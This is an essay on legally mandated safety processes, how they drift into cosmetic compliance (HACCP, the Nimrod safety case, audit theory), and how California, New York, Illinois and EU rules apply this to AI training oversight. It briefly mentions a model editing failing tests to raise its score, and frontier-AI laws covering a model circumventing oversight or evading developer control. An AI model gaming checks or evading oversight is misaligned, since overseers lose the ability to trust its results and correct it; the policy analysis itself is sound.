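# What keeps legally required safety processes substantive, and what this means for the oversight of AI training

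## What a mandated safety process is and why governments use it

A mandated safety process is a set of steps that a firm must by law carry out and document to find and reduce risk. Meat plants in the United States must work out where bacteria could get into their product and how to keep them out. Chemical plants must study how each of their processes could fail. Offshore oil operators must run a safety management system. Several governments now place similar duties on companies that train the most capable AI models. In each case, the government largely lets the firm choose its precautions, but requires it to analyze the risks, write a plan and, usually, keep records that an inspector can read.

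The American rules were written to address the limits of older ones. For most of the twentieth century, federal meat inspectors checked carcasses by sight and smell, which cannot detect microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) began requiring plants to make their own plans for preventing contamination. In the chemical industry, the turning point was a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed more than 2,000 people. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its rule on managing hazardous processes in 1992. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gave the approach the name that is still used.

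### Three ways to regulate a risk

A government that wants fewer people to die in office fires can prescribe the technology, for example by requiring every owner to hang a warning sign in set colours. It can set a performance standard, which prescribes the result, by making the owner show that everybody can leave the building within a set time. Or it can require management, which means that the owner analyses the threats, writes a safety programme, runs it and revises it at regular intervals. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018), a chapter from the body that advises the US government on science and engineering, sorts rules in much the same way and adds liability, where the state names no precaution and makes the firm pay if harm occurs. Terms in this field are used inconsistently, and some officials call management rules "performance-based", although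 such rules fix no level of performance.

Real regimes combine these instruments. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) details how US pipeline regulation does this. Corrosion of buried steel is well understood, so the regulator requires operators to run a protective low-voltage current through the pipe. To prevent bursting, it gives a formula for the maximum safe pressure and lets the designer choose the steel and wall thickness that will meet it. The chance that an excavator will hit a pipe, and the number of people who would be nearby, depend on whether the pipe runs under a wheat field or a suburb. So besides the compulsory "call before you dig" system, each operator must write its own programme for preventing excavation damage.

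### When management is the right thing to require

Coglianese and Lazer reduce the choice to two questions about the regulator's costs: how expensive it is to measure the result that matters, or a close proxy for it, and how much firms differ from one another and change over time. If measurement is cheap, a performance standard will usually do, since it lets each firm find its own least costly way to comply. If firms run similar operations with stable technology, the regulator can find a good precaution once and prescribe it to everyone. The case for management-based regulation is strongest when firms differ greatly or keep changing and the regulator cannot readily observe results.

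Food and chemicals both fit this description. OSHA's chemical rule covered more than 25,000 facilities, from drug makers to public sewage works. Even in juice making, a narrow trade, no two producers use the same ingredients, process and building, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Laboratories can test meat, but only in samples, and the meat sometimes has to ship before the results come back. No test can show whether a chemical plant is about to explode. The people who run a plant know its weak points far better than a visiting official does, and a mandated safety process is meant to use that knowledge.

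Knowing about a hazard does not give a firm a reason to spend money on it. Coglianese and Lazer model the firm's decision in two stages. The firm first decides whether to plan, at a cost C. By planning, it learns M, the value to the firm of carrying out the plan, which may be negative. Before planning, it knows only the expected value, E(M). Left alone, the firm plans if E(M) is greater than C, and carries out the plan if M is positive. Suppose a study has a one-in-ten chance of finding a change that saves the firm $1 million. E(M) is then $100,000, and the firm will pay for any study that costs less. Now suppose the state forces firms to carry out what their studies find, and there is also a one-in-ten chance of finding a change that benefits only the public and costs the firm $2 million. E(M) drops to minus $100,000, so the firm would rather not do the study.

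So it matters a good deal what exactly the state enforces:

| Does the firm expect planning to pay? | Does carrying out the plan pay? | What the state must enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing | Firms in the European Union's voluntary environmental management scheme |
| No | Yes | Planning | Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan, with the planning open to view | Voluntary environmental systems that turn up costly improvements |
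| No | No | Both | Food safety |

The Massachusetts law requires firms to plan for using fewer toxic chemicals, but not to follow the plan. About 80% of surveyed facilities still reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. But Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is the bottom row, where the plan would lose the firm money and the firm won't follow it voluntarily. A firm will carry out such a plan only if the penalty it expects for not doing so is bigger than the loss. The expected penalty depends on the size of the sanction and the chance that somebody notices.

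That chance is the instrument's main weakness. The state requires management because it cannot easily observe results and does not know each plant well enough to prescribe, and its inspectors face the same two limits. They cannot measure the risk to tell a serious plan from an empty one, and without knowing the plant they will struggle to see what the hazard analysis leaves out. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge in their conclusion that the conditions that defeat the other two instruments may also make it hard for government to determine what "good management" is. They also point out that a firm can use the expertise the rule relies on to recognize which hazards no inspector would ever find.

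The early years of food planning bear this out. The FDA visited fish processors once a year and examined a single product line. In about half of those visits the line was not running, so the inspector read the paperwork and left. Meat plants have USDA inspectors on site continuously, and yet when the department reviewed 47 of them in depth in 2000–01 it found significant violations of the planning rule in 44, mostly because the hazard analysis was incomplete. (Those 47 were under 1% of the plants it inspects, and may not have been typical.)

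This is a reason to use management-based regulation carefully, but it is far from showing that such regulation fails. The same article reports encouraging trends in contamination and illness after the food rules came in, though these before-and-after comparisons don't control for other causes. It is harder to say how management-based regulation compares with the alternatives. In 2018, the National Academies' *Summary Assessment* found that systematic research on which type of rule works, and under what conditions, was lacking.

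### The cycle, and what the regulator still has to decide

Most management-based rules follow a loop that managers call plan-do-check-act, or the Deming cycle. In the food version, Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a plant plans by drawing a flow chart of its production, listing the hazards at each stage and picking out the "critical control points", such as cooking, where it can remove or reduce them. It also sets a limit for each point, such as a minimum temperature. The "do" step is running the line within those limits. The plant checks by taking readings as often as the plan prescribes and keeping records of them. If a reading falls outside the limit, the plant acts by finding and removing the cause, taking steps to prevent a repeat and keeping the affected food off the market. It also has to evaluate whether the plan itself is working, and it uses what it learns to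 revise the plan.

A legislature that adopts this loop still has to decide how detailed the plan must be. Massachusetts requires a "good faith and reasonable effort" to identify ways of using fewer toxic chemicals. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents lists eight matters that a plant's operating instructions must cover, from first start-up to equipment inspections, and requires refresher training at least every three years. If the terms are vague, inspectors can't enforce them consistently, and some may read the ambiguities in the firm's favour. Very specific terms bring back the rigidity that this approach was supposed to avoid. The National Academies reported that, as of 2018, the US pipeline agency was making its rules more prescriptive because operators found them ambiguous, while the British and Norwegian offshore regulators held back for fear that too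 much direction would weaken operators' sense of responsibility.

Regulators differ in whether they approve safety plans in advance. Britain's offshore regulator requires operators to submit a safety case before work begins. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an installation is acceptably safe for its stated use. American pipeline operators keep their plans on file until an inspector asks for them. Canada approved fish processors' plans in advance and the United States did not, which Coglianese and Lazer attribute to money. They argue that early approval makes most sense when nobody can specify in advance what an acceptable plan looks like, or when firms are likely to treat planning as a paper exercise. Regulators still need to inspect sites after approving plans, and approving plans for thousands of sites is prohibitively expensive.

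Regulators must also decide who inspects and how often. An inspector who visits once a year can check that a firm has a refrigeration unit, but not that it keeps its work surfaces clean, since the firm may clean them only when someone is watching. Some regulators let firms hire private auditors, which saves public money and can bring in people who know the type of facility well. But the auditor then has an incentive to please the firm, and the regulator must judge both whether the firm complied and, if it did not, whether the auditor should have caught it.

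### Telling substantive from cosmetic compliance

Substantive compliance means carrying out a required process in a way that changes decisions and reduces the risk the law addresses. Cosmetic compliance means having the required structures and documents without the changes in conduct they are meant to produce. A firm can produce complete documentation in either case, so the documentation alone doesn't show whether its compliance is substantive.

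An observer can check whether a safety process is substantive by asking for an example of a decision it changed, such as a stopped production line or a delayed launch, with the date and the name of the person who decided. On an unannounced visit, the observer can compare the written procedure with what the night shift does. A year of readings with nothing out of limits deserves suspicion in any plant where machines wear out. A hazard analysis also deserves suspicion if it lists only hazards that an outsider would have guessed and that are all cheap to fix.

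None of these signs is proof, because a firm that already managed its hazards well may have had little to change, and its records could look like those of a firm that never tried. The firms' responses to an unwelcome finding are more telling, because that is when they behave differently. The best evidence of whether the risk itself has fallen is an outcome measure, meaning a measurement of the harm, or of a close proxy, taken independently of the firm's paperwork. If the harm is a rare catastrophe, a year without one is weak evidence either way.

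### How developers train an AI model, and what training oversight is

An advanced AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function with billions of numbers that are adjusted during training. In pretraining, the first and longest-established stage, the developer runs enormous amounts of text, and often images, through the network and has it predict each next fragment from what came before. A formula called the loss function scores how wrong the prediction was, and an algorithm shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of repetitions, the network can continue almost any text and has picked up grammar, facts and programming. Nobody wrote these abilities in, so the developer has to test the network to find out what they are.

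A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous requests, so the developer trains it further. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict those preferences, then adjusts the main model towards answers that score well. Because human judgements are slow and expensive, developers also use AI feedback, where a model compares the answers according to written principles. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks. The model attempts mathematics problems, programming jobs or long sequences of actions on a computer, an automatic checker scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This may include behaviour the developer did not intend. For example, a model whose task is to make failing software tests pass can raise its score by editing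 the tests.

Training oversight is the set of human and automated checks on what a model learns and does while the developer trains and tests it. Staff filter the data and review tasks and checkers for loopholes. They test intermediate versions for dangerous abilities, and some of them red-team the model, which means deliberately attacking it to see what it will do. A training run generates far more text than people could read, so automated monitors, often AI models themselves, scan it and pass suspicious cases to a person. Developers can also restrict the model's access to things such as the open internet. Someone also has to decide whether to continue, change or stop the run. Nearly all of this happens inside the company, so a regulator sees it mainly through the company's records.

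### The case for applying the instrument to AI

Two decades after the original article, Coglianese applied its argument to AI with Crum, a computer scientist. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) objects to the term "guardrails" because it suggests a fixed barrier beside a known road. AI has too many uses for that, including steering cars, sorting job applicants and recommending videos to teenagers, and small changes in data or training settings can greatly change a model's behaviour. Rules that prescribe specific measures are therefore likely to miss problems. For example, a ban on using race as a variable will not end discrimination if the model can pick up the same pattern from postal codes. Performance standards also work poorly for general-purpose models, because the harmful outputs are too numerous, too hard to define or impossible for an outsider to monitor. The paper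 instead proposes a "leash", which would require the firm to document what its system is for and how it could fail, set up procedures to find and reduce the risks, and keep people watching throughout training and use. Regulators could see the records, and narrower rules could still apply where a remedy is obvious, such as making a chatbot offer a crisis line to someone who asks about self-harm.

Most of this is argument by elimination. The evidence cited that the instrument works is lower toxic emissions and fewer foodborne illnesses under planning rules in other industries, with none yet from AI. The argument also fits the AI sector as a whole better than it fits frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies are few and train their models in broadly similar stages, but it is still hard to prescribe rules for them because the technology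 changes quickly and has an open-ended range of uses. Because there are so few of them, a regulator could approve their plans in advance without the cost of approving thousands, which put that option out of reach for many food and chemical regulators.

Coglianese and Crum leave open three questions about implementation. The first is when to require a leash. They suggest asking whether the task would need regulation if a human did it, and what the worst outcome could be. For a film recommender, that may be a cancelled subscription. An AI system should be compared with the people or systems that do the job now, which also make mistakes.

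The second is which measures to require, and how strictly. They would require more of general-purpose models than of narrow tools, and more where a training method or data set has already caused problems, such as leaking sensitive information. The regulator should also work out where a fault would come from, because different causes call for different precautions. The firm may have bad aims, it may have decent aims but a training objective that fails to express them, or the system may not do what either the firm or the regulator wants.

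The last question is what role people should play in oversight. People inside the firm might audit the model, contribute expert judgement to its training or work alongside it in use, and the rule has to specify which. Coglianese and Crum expect required management to become a formality unless a regulator or another third party audits it. An auditor can do little without information about how the firm trained the model and how the model operates. Coglianese and Crum leave open what that information should be, and whether test results should go to the regulator alone or to the public as well.

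## How a required process becomes cosmetic

A required process can become cosmetic even when everyone involved acts honestly and sensibly. Some firms do forge records, but most of the research on the subject describes a more gradual change. A legislature imposes a vague duty. Lawyers and compliance staff work out what it might mean, and firms set up the offices, policies and documents they recommend. Auditors check that the offices and documents exist, and eventually regulators and courts treat their existence as proof that the firm did its duty, even if nobody has examined the risk.

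This sequence combines the accounts of three scholars, none of whom describes all of it. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec explains the early steps. The sociologist Lauren Edelman explains how visible structures spread and why courts accept them, and the accounting scholar Michael Power explains what happens once auditors become involved.

### From a vague duty to accepted proof

Economists call a contract incomplete when it leaves gaps for the parties to fill later, which they can do to their own advantage. Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, applies this idea to legislation. A statute that demands "effective" precautions leaves agencies, courts and firms to define "effective" as they implement and enforce the law. Businesses and their compliance advisers have the most at stake in the definition, and Krawiec thinks enthusiasts for cooperative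 regulation underestimate how much these groups will shape it in their own favor.

Under American sentencing guidelines, a company that commits a crime may receive a lighter sentence if it had an "effective" programme for preventing and detecting crime. The 2001 version listed minimum steps for such a programme, and added that failing to prevent the offence in question did not by itself make the programme ineffective. This is fair, because even a good programme will miss some offences in a large company. But it also gives less weight to the plainest evidence that a programme didn't work, so the court has to rely more on the list of steps.

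Managers mostly learn what a law requires from a lawyer, a personnel officer or a consultant. These advisers have an incentive to interpret the law broadly, since that protects the client if something goes wrong and creates work for the adviser. Krawiec writes that ethics and compliance consulting was a multi-billion-dollar business even before the 2001 accounting scandal at the energy company Enron increased demand again. She cites an estimate that American companies were spending $200 million to $300 million a year on diversity training alone, with mixed results.

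The advisers usually recommend something an outsider can see. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but barely defined it. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman used a survey of 346 American organizations to trace how employers responded. Many opened equal-opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination rules. It is much easier for an employer to show a judge an office and a rulebook than to show that it doesn't discriminate. Edelman calls such offices and rules symbolic structures because they signal attention to the law, whatever else they do. A complaints office can be symbolic in this sense and still settle complaints.

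Auditors have the same difficulty as the inspectors who visited fish plants when the line was not running. They cannot repeat a year of the firm's work, so they examine how the firm checks itself. They ask whether a procedure exists, who signed the form and what happened to the exceptions. Power argued in his essay *The Audit Society* (1994) that auditing in general had shifted from examining what organizations do to examining how they monitor it. Organizations then have an incentive to make themselves auditable by arranging their work to leave the evidence an auditor will look for.

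*There is no such thing as audit society* (Maltby, 2007), a hostile reading of Power, quotes his argument that nobody objects because the arrangement suits both auditors and regulators. The public expects an audit to provide more assurance than it does, so auditors can charge fees to match that expectation and regulators can appear to have the problem under control.

In the last step, courts begin to accept an employer's compliance structures as evidence of fair treatment. In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman, Krieger, Eliason and colleagues (2011) coded 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges sometimes only mentioned the structures, sometimes treated them as relevant evidence, and sometimes deferred to them, inferring fair treatment from a structure's existence without asking whether it worked. Deference became more common over the period. In 1998 the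 Supreme Court gave employers a partial defence against claims of harassment by supervisors. In some cases, an employer could escape liability by showing that it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the available procedures.

In a companion article, *Organizational Misconduct*, Krawiec attributes the problem to courts and agencies not knowing enough about which structures work. Once a court accepts a structure, any competent lawyer will advise clients to adopt it. The regulated firms have then supplied most of what is now the fairly settled meaning of a vague duty. Edelman calls this circular process legal endogeneity.

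Krawiec expects two kinds of damage. First, a firm that profits from breaking the law can copy the outward signs of an effective programme, carry on as before and face a lighter penalty. Sometimes the managers gain while the firm bears the losses, which gives them even less reason to want a programme that works. Second, a firm that already behaves well has to buy the same programme, because somebody in any large organization will eventually break the rules, and a firm without the usual structures will then look negligent. But Krawiec thinks most managers want to prevent violations, and that some use their compliance programmes to do it.

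### Why honest compliance can still fail

Power's book *The Audit Society* (1997), which grew out of his essay, describes two ways an audit can fail. One is decoupling, where the organization creates a unit to deal with the auditors and everybody else works as before. The other is colonization, where the audit changes the organization's core work for the worse. For example, teachers whose school depends on its test results may stop teaching whatever the test leaves out. A regulator who responds to decoupling with more frequent and more intrusive audits may therefore cause colonization.

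In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Bromley and Powell use "decoupling" more broadly and distinguish two kinds. Policy-practice decoupling is a gap between a firm's written policy and what its staff do. Means-ends decoupling occurs when staff follow the policy but it does not produce its intended result.

Suppose a chemical plant's policy requires two engineers to test every relief valve each month. If one engineer does the test and signs for both, that is policy-practice decoupling. An inspector can catch it by comparing the signatures with the shift rota, and a colleague can report it. If both engineers test every valve on time and record the results accurately, but the danger in this plant comes from corroded pipes, which the policy doesn't cover, that is means-ends decoupling. An auditor won't find this problem by comparing the policy, the records and the engineers'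 conduct, because all three agree. Somebody has to ask whether testing valves prevents the accidents this plant is likely to have, which requires either an outcome measure or a person who knows the plant well enough to doubt the policy.

The same could happen to an AI developer. Its safety framework is its written policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The framework might require staff to test every new model for the ability to help build a biological weapon. The staff might run every test and publish the results in full. But if their questions fail to reveal an ability that the model has, they will have complied with the framework without reducing the risk.

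Bromley and Powell think organizations are moving from policy-practice decoupling, where they ignore their own policies, towards means-ends decoupling, where they carry out policies that nobody has shown to work. Pressure for transparency drives this shift by making policies harder to ignore. The extra staff and procedures then take resources away from the organization's main work. Means-ends decoupling is most likely where results are hard to measure, which is unfortunately also where Coglianese and Lazer consider management-based regulation most suitable.

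### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had almost certainly reached a hot-air duct low in the fuselage, in a bay that the crew could not get to and that had no automatic fire suppression. Most of the wreckage later disappeared, so investigators relied on photographs and recording equipment from the crash site, and they could not establish where the fuel came from. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the government's inquiry, thought the fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling.

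Haddon-Cave's report, *The Nimrod Review*, appeared on 28 October 2009. Much of it concerns the Nimrod's safety case, a document that regulations of September 2002 required for every British military aircraft. Work on it had started in 2001. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Engineers had introduced serious design flaws into the aircraft in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. In the Review's executive summary (available online as Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*), Haddon-Cave concludes that a competent safety case would have exposed the resulting fire risks and prevented the accident.

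The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case mostly assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years, so they were documenting what they thought they already knew. When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot-air duct, was in both categories. For many of the open hazards, the company only vaguely recommended further work. Its representatives nevertheless gave the impression that the job was complete, and Haddon-Cave found that they deliberately did not disclose how much work remained.

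The ministry's team put a relatively junior person in charge of the project and signed off the work without reading the reports carefully. QinetiQ signed off without reading any of them. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. He also said that the ministry had outsourced the safety case entirely. That is a little unfair to BAE Systems, because the ministry's own team afterwards went through the open hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable".

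Some of the contents were simply false. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, guidance from the body that now regulates British military flying, compares several claims with the real aircraft:

| Claim in the safety case | The aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | It had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | It was in routine use throughout flights, to supply extra air conditioning |
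| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some parts |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and by 2006 operational aircraft had a leak every fortnight |

The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, could have corrected the entries on the duct's use and the fuel leaks, but they took no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed. People could open the full version from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. The false claim about fire suppression may have done further harm, because a reader who believed it had less reason to ask how a fire might start in that part of the aircraft.

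Much of this was policy-practice decoupling. The ministry's team did not follow its own safety management plan, and BAE Systems concealed unfinished work. More honesty would have helped, but it would not have removed the assumption that the aircraft was safe. People who sincerely believe this will search old design documents for confirmation, and Haddon-Cave found that writers of military safety cases commonly did so. They described an aircraft as its designers had drawn it decades earlier and argued that it was safe instead of asking what might make it dangerous.

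He also found that consultants wrote long reports to justify their invoices and to give the reports "thud factor". In some consultancies, secretaries had prepared the safety cases. Auditors then checked the process but not the substance. Lord Cullen had heard similar evidence about railway safety cases during his inquiry into the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. A former inspector of railways told him that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

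*Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, draws a parallel with a butcher who caused a food poisoning outbreak. His food safety (HACCP) plan included invented quality awards and cooling rates that no meat could achieve. It left out the bought-in products whose mishandling caused the outbreak. The inspectors who visited him noticed none of this.

Haddon-Cave lists the safety case as only one of seven factors that built up over three decades and contributed to the loss of XV230. While the engineers were preparing the safety case, the ministry was trying to cut its logistics costs by 20% in five years. In *XV230 Chapter 13*, the part of the Review on this period, Haddon-Cave concludes that safety "slipped off the top of the agenda". In November 2004 a section of the same hot-air system burst on another Nimrod, but nobody took the warning seriously enough.

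Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he considers invaluable if people use them properly. He wanted the ministry to write them itself, keep them short, give crews and maintainers a major role, and rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. In *Nimrod Review*, a statement that December, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including one for a new independent regulator. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems had already apologised and accepted full responsibility for failing to apply its own procedures properly.

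These reforms did not end the problem, and the name "risk case" did not catch on. The Military Aviation Authority later found that safety cases too often collected evidence without an argument to connect it. Its audits found that people across military aviation poorly understood the purpose of a robust safety case. It commissioned outside research, which reported in October 2016, and rewrote its rules in response.

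### How well the theory holds up

Maltby argues that Power asserts the audit society more than he demonstrates it. He declines to define an audit, so financial, medical and environmental audits all count as instances of one phenomenon. She points out that a personal trainer's "audit" of a client's muscles would count too. She cites Hood and colleagues (2004), who studied public management in eight countries and found no dramatic growth in the role of audit. They called Power's thesis a textbook case of selecting on the dependent variable, meaning that he collected examples of audit spreading and did not look for places where it had stayed the same or shrunk.

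She also mentions audits that seem to have worked. In 1997 the accounting firm Ernst & Young reported lethal dangers to workers making Nike shoes in Vietnam, even though Nike had commissioned and paid for the audit. In the mid-nineteenth century, small shareholders in the cotton companies of Oldham, in northern England, used amateur auditors from among themselves and relied heavily on the accounts, which local newspapers printed. She also suggests that much of the complaint about auditing comes from professionals who resent having to account for themselves.

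Power later modified his position. In *The Audit Implosion* (2000), he shifted his focus from outside auditors to the internal controls on which regulators increasingly relied. In *Evaluating the Audit Explosion* (2003), on Maltby's reading, he conceded that the evidence of harmful effects was growing but far from conclusive. He also gave a more complicated picture of the typical audited professional, who games the system and is tired of it, but agrees that public accountability is good and knows that the past was no golden age. Maltby remains unimpressed, partly because Power proposed that researchers concentrate on finding negative consequences, which is a poor way to test whether there are any.

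Her objections seriously weaken the claim that empty auditing has spread everywhere. They do much less to weaken the narrower claim that matters for mandated safety processes, which is that an auditor who checks only the firm's system can approve a system that doesn't work. That plainly happened with the Nimrod. But Hood's point about selection applies here too, because governments hold inquiries after aircraft crash. If a safety case leads an engineer to reroute a duct and the aircraft lands safely for another 20 years, nobody writes a report about it. Cases like the Nimrod can therefore show how a process becomes cosmetic, but not how often this happens.

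Krawiec draws on broader evidence and reports that little of it supports the belief that internal compliance programmes reduce misconduct, while a growing body of it suggests they do not. Such evidence is hard to interpret because a firm that opens a complaints line will hear about more violations, and so may look worse even as its conduct improves. Her cases also come mainly from employment, securities and criminal law. She does not conclude that every form of cooperative regulation must fail, and the falls in food contamination after the HACCP rules came in support her on that point, though not conclusively.

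Some structures begin as decoration and later acquire some force. Edelman allowed for this in her 1992 article. A firm that opens an equal-opportunity office for appearances has to staff it, and the staff may believe in the office's purpose and press managers to act on it. Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) describes a similar case at a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency's leaders adopted a new budgeting policy on paper but went on distributing money as before. To keep up the appearance, they hired people who understood the new methods. These recruits believed in the policy, and as they gained influence the agency began to follow it. The study covers only one agency, and the change depended on whom it happened to hire.

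*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) used a much larger sample of 708 private American workplaces, with data from 1971 to 2002. Where employers made particular people responsible for diversity, such as a committee or a full-time member of staff, the share of women and Black people in management tended to rise afterwards. Diversity training did little by itself, and worked better in workplaces where somebody had that responsibility. The data don't include employers' reasons for setting up committees, so they can't show how many of the successful ones were cosmetic at first. Still, an inspector who suspects that a firm created its safety committee for show may learn more by asking what the members do now than why the firm appointed them.

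## What current rules require of AI developers during training

Much like the fish processors, frontier developers now write their own safety processes, are legally required to follow them, and show officials mostly documents. As of early December 2026, California's *SB 53* (2025) is the only American state law of this kind in force. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, takes effect the same day, but its duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor start a year later. The European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The White House has a voluntary accord with six companies, and the FRONTIER Act is still a proposal.

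| Law | Who writes the safety process | Stages it reaches | Who sees the evidence | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer | Release and internal use; training only by implication | The public sees the framework and release reports. The state's Office of Emergency Services gets summaries on internal use | Publish a framework and follow it |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer | As in California | As in California, but a new office in the Department of Financial Services gets the summaries | Publish a detailed framework and follow it |
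| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | As in California | As in California, but the state's emergency management agency gets the summaries. An outside auditor sees unredacted material, and the state gets a redacted audit report | Publish a framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit of whether it did |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | The developer, under headings that the Code sets | Development, release and use, if the model goes on the EU market | The European Commission's AI Office | Assess and reduce the risks and, under the Code, justify accepting what remains |

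### The reasoning behind SB 53

The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which based its principles on "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning. AI changes so fast that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Because the companies have most of the technical expertise, the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies then check the companies' claims.

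The "trust" half is Coglianese and Lazer's old argument that the people who run a plant know its weak points best. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly describes the law as favoring disclosure over controls or limits on what models can do, in the belief that future policy will need the information.

The statute contains much less on the "verify" half. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the California report's warning that "Transparency alone is insufficient". The California report gave the example of tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding despite the available evidence, and proposed independent verification as the remedy. SB 53 doesn't require it. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess its risks, and must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved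 in assessing each new model. The law sets no minimum for that involvement, so a developer could apparently comply by disclosing that there was none.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that argues against using SB 53 as a national model, expects California to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases unless there is outside verification. This main worry seems right. The state's attorney general can easily spot a company that has published no framework, but discovering that a company's tests were too weak to find anything would be much harder, because someone would have to see the tests. SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith, and it protects some employees who report dangers. But it gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to enter a laboratory or demand the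 work behind a summary.

### What the developer has to write down

The three state laws share most of their wording, so this section describes SB 53 and notes where the other two differ. They define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

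These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

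SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including deciding whether a model has dangerous capabilities, responding to those capabilities, protecting unreleased models from theft, and making sure its own staff carry out the framework. The law itself sets no threshold, minimum test or acceptable level of risk. A developer faces a civil penalty if it breaks its own framework, but it appears to comply if it follows a poor one.

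One of the ten subjects is how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Where official standards are missing, the companies covered by the law will do much to establish that consensus, and their frameworks will then cite it, which is the kind of pattern Krawiec describes.

The developer can also change its commitments. It must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Suppose a framework says that two engineers will read a sample of the model's output every week of a training run. If the company decides halfway through a run to have software do this instead, it can amend the framework and publish its reasons afterwards, without any official's approval. Outsiders can still compare the two versions and ask what prompted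 the change, which was harder when frameworks were voluntary and companies could drop them without explanation.

New York's wording is slightly stricter than California's. The bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten subjects. An official who receives three vague paragraphs on monitoring therefore has better grounds to object in New York than in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's comparison, calls the two states' framework requirements identical, but that is true only of the lists of subjects.

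New York's new office can also make rules, and according to Morrison Foerster, it may impose further reporting or publication requirements to promote safety and transparency. This power could matter more than the difference in wording, because the office can ask for something it finds missing without waiting for the legislature.

### Release, internal use and training

The state laws are most specific about release. A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and any other steps it took under its framework. It may be part of the system card, the technical document that companies already tend to issue with a new model.

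The laws also cover internal use, because a company may use a powerful model for months on its own research and programming before any customer sees it. The framework must cover how the developer reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", and how it manages the risks of such use, including the risk that the model will circumvent oversight mechanisms. Every three months, the developer must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California it may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the Office of Emergency Services in writing, whereas in New York and Illinois the agency has to agree to the change.

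The word "any" means the developer must summarize whatever assessments it makes, but this provision doesn't set how many it must make or how thorough they should be. The summaries are also confidential and exempt from public records laws in all three states, so an outside researcher who doubts a company's account of its internal use will have only the published framework to consult.

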